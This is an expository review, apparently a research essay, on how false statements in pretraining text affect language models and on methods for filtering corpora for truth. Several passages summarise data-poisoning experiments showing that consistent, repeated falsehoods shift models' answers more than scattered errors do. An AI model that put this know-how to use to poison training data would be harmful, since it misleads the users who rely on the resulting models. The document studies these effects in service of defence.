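Comparing the right solution with a single wrong one exaggerates a model's preference for truth, but it helps show whether users will get the right answer, because a chatbot often gives the answer the model assigns the highest probability. If the right answer has 40% of the probability and twelve wrong answers share the other 60% equally, each wrong answer has only 5%, and the chatbot will usually be right.

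When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions, those trained on scattered errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained on consistent errors solved 35.5%. Half of the solutions in each corpus were correct. The smaller models showed the same gap, including those whose shares did not indicate a preference for truth.

When errors in the training data are random, a model can give correct solutions more probability than their share of the data. With four random wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution still received 36.1% of the probability, compared with 20% if the model had matched the training frequencies. Consistent errors mislead models more. When 60% of the training solutions followed a false rule, the smallest models favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they favored it in 90%.

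Training on a large corpus may therefore cancel out random mistakes but not consistent falsehoods. A quality filter that lets through a hundred pages with a hundred different wrong boiling points for water probably does less harm than one that lets through a hundred pages with the same wrong figure, even if both let through the same share of false pages. Similarly, the haphazard errors of a crawler-poisoning service may matter less than a false claim that many websites repeat. Removing duplicate text reduces that repetition only if the websites also use the same wording.

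### From mathematics to claims about the world

A model can learn to calculate the answer to a multiplication problem, but it has to memorize that the capital of Kyrgyzstan is Bishkek, much as it would memorize a false answer. The true answer may still have an advantage, because travel guides, maps and news reports are all consistent with it. That advantage would presumably be smallest for subjects that few other pages mention.

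Krestnikov tested whether the earlier results hold for ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version, a program replaced names consistently, so that France became Japan everywhere. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favored the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so the result for consistent errors seems to carry over. The result for scattered errors remains unconfirmed, because random replacements can turn one paragraph into too many versions to add up their probabilities. Without that sum, a model that only matches frequencies would appear to favor the truth.

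Krestnikov's models also started with no knowledge. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) instead started with Qwen2.5 models, which had already learned many facts, and trained them further on text about 52 well-known facts. Each fact had a single false alternative, such as the claim that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal.

| False share of the added text | Answers giving the false alternative |
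|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

As in the mathematics experiments, models gave a repeated falsehood as their answer more often as its share of the added text rose. Even when all the added text was false, however, they gave the false answer at most about 64% of the time. Many of their other answers matched neither the true nor the false version, and prior knowledge may also have made the models less likely to adopt the falsehood. The added text covered only these facts, so the exposure was far more concentrated than in a web crawl.

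Style also affects what a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each life had two conflicting versions, which were written in different styles and appeared equally often. The model favored details from newspaper-style text over those from social-media-style text 60.7% of the time, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. A false page in formal prose could therefore be more likely to pass the filter than a true page in casual prose, and the model may also give it more weight.

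This preference probably comes from earlier training. When Li, Cao and colleagues attributed claims to invented newspapers, the model learned to favor the newspapers whose other claims agreed with most of the training text. If formal text has usually agreed with the rest of the web, a model could have learned to favor it in the same way.

More pretraining may not fix the problem. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of the OLMo 3 models saved at different points in training. They gave each version some obviously true and obviously false statements as examples, then tested it on surprising truths and common misconceptions. Accuracy repeatedly rose and fell during training, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. This is discouraging because common misconceptions are consistent falsehoods from the real world. But a wrong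 answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact, since it may have learned from the examples to pick out what sounds true instead of what is true.

Training on false statements can also have a large effect in one test and a small effect in another. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capitals, with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. A second test used the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick a capital from eight cards. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. It also picked other wrong cities more often, so counting only the false capital would understate the damage.

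The distinction between scattered and consistent errors is less clear in Tian and Rizoiu's study of real misinformation. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely claimed police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In three training runs, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text and three of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure as 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

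Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the false story. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" produced claims of such arrests in 58% of the models' answers when they gave the number as 24, and in 67% when they gave it as 183. Passages that described criminal charges produced no such claims, even with the inflated number.

Errors can therefore differ in their details but support the same false conclusion. If ten posts gave ten different numbers of arson arrests, the model might not learn any one number but still learn that arsonists had caused the fires. Checking the models' answers only for the figure of 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

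## Attempts to filter for truth

If false text harms a model, developers can try to remove it before training. They can judge a page by its website, use a model to rate how accurate the text seems, look for pages that contain many facts, or check each claim against evidence. Only the last method tests whether the text is true, and it takes by far the most work.

### Blocking websites and topics

Developers at the Latvian company Tilde wanted to keep Russian propaganda out of the training text for TildeOpen, their open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how they began with lists of websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which EU countries have banned. Comparing a page's address with a list takes almost no computation.

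The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they also filtered it by topic. They sorted the text into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that groups documents by words that tend to occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which cut about 5% of the Russian documents.

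The topic filter can't separate true pages from false ones. It removes an accurate history of the siege of Leningrad along with an invented story about Ukraine. It also removes Russian-language reporting by independent journalists, which might have corrected the propaganda. A developer who can't tell good reporting from propaganda may reasonably prefer to train on neither, but the model then has to learn about these subjects mostly from text in other languages.

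Blocking websites is more precise, but it also removes accurate pages and misses false ones elsewhere. For example, if 50 of 1,000 pages are on blocked sites, and 15 of those 50 are false along with 100 of the other 950, blocking removes 15 false pages and 35 accurate ones. The share of accurate pages rises only from 88.5% to 89.5%, because most of the false pages are on unrated sites. Copying adds to the problem, since most of the Chinese state-media text that Waight and colleagues found was on other kinds of sites.

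Someone also has to decide which sites are unreliable. *TildeOpen LLM* credits Latvia's media regulator, among others, with getting propaganda sites banned, but a Russian regulator would draw up a very different list. Labels from a single rater can also change over time. Li, Haider and colleagues got noticeably different figures for English-language state media with labels from 2022 than with labels from 2025.

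A developer can use ratings without deleting anything. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal from the developers of Meta's Llama models to repeat documents from the most reliable sources. Developers can also label each text with its source. Such labels could help a model learn to rely on publishers that usually agree with the rest of its training text, as in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment with invented newspapers, but claims that agree with the majority can still be false.

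There is little direct evidence on how attempts to filter for truth affect a model's accuracy. TildeOpen does better than similar-sized models on language tasks and about as well on tests of knowledge, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the exclusions. Li and colleagues' DCLM experiments with PageRank and with added Wikipedia and books come somewhat closer to testing this, but they didn't use reliability ratings or measure accuracy.

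A better test would be to train two small models, one with the blocked sites and one without, and ask both about the subjects those sites cover. It should count the true answers that the filtered model loses as well as the false ones it avoids.

### Asking a model whether a text is accurate

A language model can rate single pages instead of whole websites. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings in *DataMan*, with accuracy as a separate criterion. They gave GPT-4 documents that a language model had predicted unusually well or badly, and asked it to explain why. They used its explanations to derive 13 criteria, including accuracy, creativity and structural standardization, and added an overall score.

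GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, which cost $13,858, or about 39 cents a document. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce these ratings and then rated a corpus of 447 billion tokens. Peng and colleagues used each criterion separately to select 30 billion tokens and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

| Selected for | Average on two knowledge tests | Average on all ten tests |
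|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| Nothing, with 50% more text | 15.9 | 46.8 |
| Creativity | 15.2 | 47.7 |
| Style consistency | 16.2 | 48.7 |
| Accuracy | 16.6 | 47.7 |
| Structural standardization | 17.1 | 47.4 |
| Highest overall score | 17.4 | 49.1 |

Selecting for accuracy raised the knowledge score by 1.7 points over random selection, more than training on 50% more text did. But selecting for structural standardization raised it by 2.2 points, and all 13 criteria beat random selection on both averages. Selecting for creativity produced the same ten-test average as selecting for accuracy. The most likely explanation is that every criterion removes much of the same junk, so the gain is weak evidence of any benefit specific to accuracy. The knowledge tests, MMLU and Natural Questions, are hard for models this small, and differences of half a point between criteria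 may be noise.

The ratings may also be too coarse to identify the most accurate documents. Most documents in the corpus scored 4 or 5 on most criteria, and only about 7% of the text was selected. If many more than 7% of the documents scored 5 for accuracy, the rating could not distinguish among them. Selecting for accuracy would then amount to sampling from a large group of documents in which the model had detected no errors.

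Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with five human annotators on 20 documents, ten clearly good and ten clearly bad. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the annotators more than 95% of the time. This shows that it can recognize an obviously bad document, which is much easier than noticing a wrong date in a good one. The small model matched GPT-4's ratings about 80% of the time.

The share of text that a model would reject as false depends heavily on the model and the wording of the question. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 200 passages without outside sources. The passages came from SlimPajama, a cleaned corpus made up largely of web text. The table gives the share that each model labeled definitely wrong.

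| Instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for contradictions and implausible statements | 39.5% | 53.0% | 10.8% |
| Judge only factual accuracy | 7.5% | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Count only what is clearly false, and tolerate invention | 2.0% | 21.0% | 0% |

A filter based on these judgments could remove anywhere from none of the passages to more than half. Even with the same instructions to judge only accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 63 times as many passages as Llama. Tan and colleagues annotated examples by hand and concluded that GPT-4o tended to judge best. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, models agreed only weakly with human readers about defects.

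### Selecting pages with many facts

A developer can ask whether a page contains useful facts instead of whether it is accurate. QuRating did this for small models with its facts-and-trivia criterion. In the report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), the Russian search company Yandex describes a much larger effort to improve its model's factual knowledge.

Yandex first found that a small model with web search answered short factual questions much better than a larger model without it, so the answers were evidently online. It then found pages that helped answer its test questions, confirmed that training on them raised scores, and looked for those pages in its own corpus.

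Only 35% of the useful pages were in Yandex's final corpus. The filters had discarded another 24% from the raw crawl, and Yandex had never collected the remaining 41%. The filters had therefore removed about two in five of the useful pages that Yandex had collected.

That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes ordinary quality filtering improves factual knowledge. The proportions may not apply to other developers, since the pages were top search results for Russian questions and the filters were Yandex's own. But the method is useful because it starts with pages known to contain answers and checks where they disappear. Most audits start with the filter's scores, so they can't detect pages the crawler never fetched.

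Yandex doubled its raw corpus and built new classifiers. It used a large language model to label several hundred thousand documents, then trained two smaller models, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the labels. The two classified documents about equally well overall but ranked them very differently. Training on documents that the larger model scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent gains, and the smaller model had rejected some of those documents.

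Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so Yandex arranged its classifiers in a cascade. The early stages use models that need little compute, with lenient thresholds, to drop pages that are very unlikely to be useful. The 8-billion-parameter model scores only the 5% or so that remain. The cascade keeps about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute.

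Yandex trained one model on its old mixture of training text and one on its new mixture, with 2 trillion tokens each. The score on HardMultiQA, a set of difficult Russian factual questions, rose from 51.2% to 56.1%. Scores on expert questions rose from 55.3% to 59.2% in medicine and from 38.0% to 44.7% in law. The new mixture also included rewritten pages and specialized legal and medical text, so these gains can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

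The classifiers select informative pages without checking whether they are accurate. A page that dates the founding of Saint Petersburg to 1803 instead of 1703 contains as many factual claims as a correct one, and almost all the same words. As with other benchmark gains, the higher scores don't show that the new corpus had a smaller share of errors than the old one.

The next step in the pipeline could reinforce errors. Yandex had a language model rewrite about 30% of the factual pages in several forms, including stories, chronicles and questions with answers, because models learn a fact better when it appears in varied wording. In a small experiment with encyclopedia pages, training on repeated copies of the original text scored 59.5%, and mixing in rewrites and questions added 6.9 points. Varied wording would presumably help a model learn false claims too. If the original page has a wrong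 founding date, the rewrites may repeat it in a history, a tour guide's speech and a quiz answer.

### Checking claims against evidence

An automatic fact-checker splits a text into short claims, searches for evidence about each one and checks whether the evidence supports it. The share of supported claims is an estimate of the text's factual accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested a leading system that combined GPT-4 with Google search. They report that it reached an F1 score of only 0.63 at identifying false claims. A system could get that score by finding 63% of the false claims and being right about 63% of the claims it flagged. With Perplexity's model in place of GPT-4, the score was 0.53. These results are several years old, and current models should do considerably better. But even a fairly accurate checker has trouble when false claims are rare and pages contain many claims.

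A checker that catches 63% of false claims could still be wrong most of the time when it flags a claim. If it also flagged 5% of true claims (an invented figure), and 50 of every 1,000 claims on the web were false, it would flag about 32 false claims and 48 true ones.

The developer must then decide which pages to drop. If the checker's mistakes are independent, an entirely accurate page with ten claims has about a 60% chance of passing without an alarm (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and one with 50 claims has only an 8% chance. Dropping every page with an alarm would remove most of the detailed, accurate pages and favor vague ones.

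Setting a limit on the share of flagged claims works better. The accurate page with 50 claims would have two or three flagged on average, while a page of the same length with 25 false claims would have about 17. But a page with a single false claim would have about three, nearly the same as the accurate page. This method could remove pages full of falsehoods, but could not reliably find an otherwise good page with one wrong date.

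Cost is the other obstacle. The table shows the estimated cost of using a 70-billion-parameter model to check every claim in a one-trillion-token corpus.

| Item | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 50 per 1,000 tokens | 50 billion |
| Writing out claims and verdicts | 100 tokens per claim | 4.4 million GPU-hours |
| Reading the evidence | 1,000 tokens per claim | 4.9 million GPU-hours |
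| Renting the processors | $2 per GPU-hour | $19 million |
| Searching for evidence | $1 per 1,000 searches | $50 million |

The number of claims is based on *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), in which three chatbots averaged 47 to 78 claims in biographies of up to 1,000 tokens. The figure for writing comes from *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which generating 100 billion tokens with a model of this size took about 88,000 hours of H100 processor time. The figure for reading assumes 140 billion operations per token and 400 trillion operations per second on each processor. The prices and the number of tokens per claim are rough guesses.

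The total is about $70 million per trillion tokens. At that rate, checking FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens would cost about $90 million, and checking all of FineWeb would cost about $1 billion. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100-hours to score FineWeb for educational value, or 400 hours per trillion tokens. Checking claims would take more than 20,000 times as much processor time.

The estimate could easily be several times too high. Ordinary web pages probably contain fewer claims per token than biographies, and at ten claims per 1,000 tokens the cost would fall to $14 million. The same claims also appear on many pages, so a developer could store each verdict and reuse it. A private index would avoid search fees, a smaller model could do the easier checks, and a cascade like Yandex's could limit checking to pages likely to enter the corpus. With these savings, the largest developers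 could afford the checking, though most university groups could not.

Some claims can't be confirmed by searching, however much is spent on it. The only page about a village school may be the school's own, so no search can confirm when the school opened. Keeping unconfirmed claims lets in false ones about obscure subjects, while dropping them deprives the model of accurate information that appears nowhere else. When a falsehood is popular, a search may also return other pages that repeat it, and the filter could count those as support.

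Checking works best where an authoritative list exists. References to laws are simple to check because a law either exists or doesn't. When Yandex generated training text about Russian law, it checked the references to legal acts, removed the incorrect ones and left out acts no longer in force. In a small training run, the legal corpus raised the score on expert law questions by 5 points, though most of that gain may come from the added legal text rather than the checks.

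None of these projects filtered a general web corpus by verified accuracy and trained a model on the result. DataMan used a model's estimates of accuracy, and Yandex verified references only in one specialized subject. The experiment seems feasible at a small scale. Peng et al. and Wettig et al. each trained models on 30 billion tokens, and checking 60 billion tokens, enough for two such models, would cost about $4 million under the assumptions above. Researchers could then train one model on the more accurate half and another on the less accurate half, matching the halves for topic, format and length. Any difference in the models' factual answers would be much easier to attribute to accuracy than DataMan's gain.

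### Training on claims that a model already believes

Even perfectly verified text doesn't always make a model more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares ways of choosing text for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It tests three chatbots of about 7 billion parameters each on biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms.

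One kind of training text came from Wikipedia. For another, the chatbots wrote about the same subjects, and a program split their texts into claims. One of the researchers' two filters then kept claims that the matching Wikipedia page supported, according to a small model trained to compare claims with documents.

The other filter kept claims that the chatbot seemed to represent as true. It used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity while the model processes the claim. The researchers trained the probe on claims about other people, works or medical terms, labeled by comparison with reference pages.

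After filtering, another model joined the remaining claims back into prose. The researchers kept the number of claims the same across methods, because shorter texts tend to contain a smaller share of errors. These are the results for one chatbot, Mistral 7B, when it wrote biographies of people who weren't in the training text:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Claims per biography | Refusals |
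|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Its own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Its own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Its own text, claims that it believes | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on text that reflected the chatbot's own beliefs worked best, even though that text contained more errors than the text checked against Wikipedia. The same was broadly true of the other chatbots and subjects, though in one case the two filters worked almost equally well. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on real plot summaries from Wikipedia even reduced the share of supported claims in the summaries it wrote, from 47.4% to 25.8%.

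The study's explanation is that training a chatbot to state a true but unfamiliar fact, such as a minor poet's birthplace, may also teach it to state birthplaces it doesn't know. Consistent with this, the belief filter generally helped most with subjects that are rare in web text.

The more accurate biographies contained much less detail. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's biographies had about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones. After training on its beliefs, they had about eight supported claims and two or three unsupported ones, excluding refusals. Keeping random claims raised accuracy by 24 points, about half of the total improvement, without any selection for truth. The claims that only the belief filter kept were usually shorter than those that only the Wikipedia filter kept, and vaguer claims are easier to get right.

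This method would not transfer well to pretraining. Fine-tuning can teach a finished model to be more careful about what it says, but pretraining has to supply the knowledge, and a new model has no beliefs to filter by. If developers used an older model's beliefs instead, they might discard accurate reports of recent events and surprising discoveries, and keep popular misconceptions that the older model had learned. The study does show that accurate training text and an accurate model are separate goals, so developers of a truth filter for pretraining would need to test the trained model as well as the text.

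### Rewarding accurate continuations

Tan and colleagues left the corpus unchanged but replaced next-word prediction with training on rated continuations. The model writes 16 possible continuations of a passage, each 128 tokens long, and GPT-OSS-120B rates them. Training then makes the highest-rated continuation more likely and the lowest-rated one less likely.

The researchers started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained. In one version, the judge rewarded only quality, mainly coherence. In another, it also gave each continuation 1 point if it found no false statements, half a point if it found possibly false ones, and no points if it found definitely false ones.

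| Training | Average on factual tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.3 |
| Ordinary continued pretraining | 44.0 |
| Rewarded for quality | 43.6 |
| Rewarded for quality and factuality | 57.6 |

When training rewarded quality, the judge rated the new model's text above the starting model's 86.3% of the time, but the new model's factual score was no better than after ordinary training. That score rose only when the reward included factuality. This is some of the clearest evidence that optimizing for quality and optimizing for truth produce different results, at least when a language model defines both.

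Tan and colleagues describe the improvement as 36.2% over standard pretraining, but that figure is the gain over the starting model. The gain over a model that had ordinary continued pretraining is 31%.

The size of the gain depends on the test. On continuations of web text, where the judge used the same instructions as in training, the score rose from 36.6 to 63.5. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions that needs no judge, it rose from 22.4 to 27.7 in one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 in the other. These smaller gains are better evidence that the model became more accurate, because they can't come from the model learning which wording the judge prefers.

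The average also measures something besides knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model that did far better on MMLU, scored only 26.3 on the same factual average. It did well on biographies and TruthfulQA but very poorly on HaluEval, which covers question answering, dialogue and summaries. This may be because the models format or finish their answers differently, so the jump to 57.6 may partly reflect improvements in how answers are formatted or finished.

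The judge's instructions treat the original web text as accurate. The judge may also use its own knowledge, but the page is its main reference, so a false page could lead it to reward a false continuation and penalize a true one. The method reduces the model's own fabrications more directly than it corrects errors in the corpus.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With 16 continuations, the judge must compare 120 pairs for quality and judge factuality 16 times, which is more than one judgment for every token in the passage. The researchers trained for 2,000 steps of 256 passages, or about 65 million tokens of continuations, a tiny fraction of a full pretraining run. They trained models from scratch only in their safety experiments, so it isn't known whether the factuality reward would work as well from the start of pretraining.

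### Rewriting pages with a stronger model

Rewriting can add knowledge to a corpus as well as change its style. Nguyen and colleagues gave web pages to Llama 3.3 70B as rough drafts and asked it to work out each page's purpose and write an improved version. Their method, REWIRE, lets the model fill gaps from its own knowledge, unlike the Wikipedia-style rewriting in Nemotron-CC. They then used a fastText classifier to select the top 10% of the rewritten pages and mixed these with the top 10% of the originals.

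| Model and training text | TruthfulQA, single answer | TruthfulQA, several answers | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, originals only | 18.5% | 32.4% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, with rewrites | 21.3% | 35.5% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, originals only | 23.4% | 36.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, with rewrites | 26.6% | 40.6% | 54.3% |

Adding the rewrites improved every score, by 1.7 to 4.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the rewrites help with truthfulness and knowledge despite the risk that Llama invents things. They didn't check the rewritten pages for accuracy, so the gains could have come from correct facts that Llama added, clearer versions of facts already on the pages, or more varied training text.

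One of their examples shows how much Llama can add. The original page is spam, a string of unrelated words and phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The rewritten version is a clear guide with three ways to put a spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Almost none of the instructions were on the original page, so training on this text mostly passes on Llama's information about the program, including any mistakes.

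In another example, a clumsy article about surgery without blood transfusions becomes fluent medical prose. The rewrite adds that the approach lowers the risk of complications from transfusions, which the original doesn't mention. That claim is plausible, but a false addition would have read just as well, and the fastText classifier that selects the rewrites would have been unlikely to reject it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future versions add a filter to verify the generated text.
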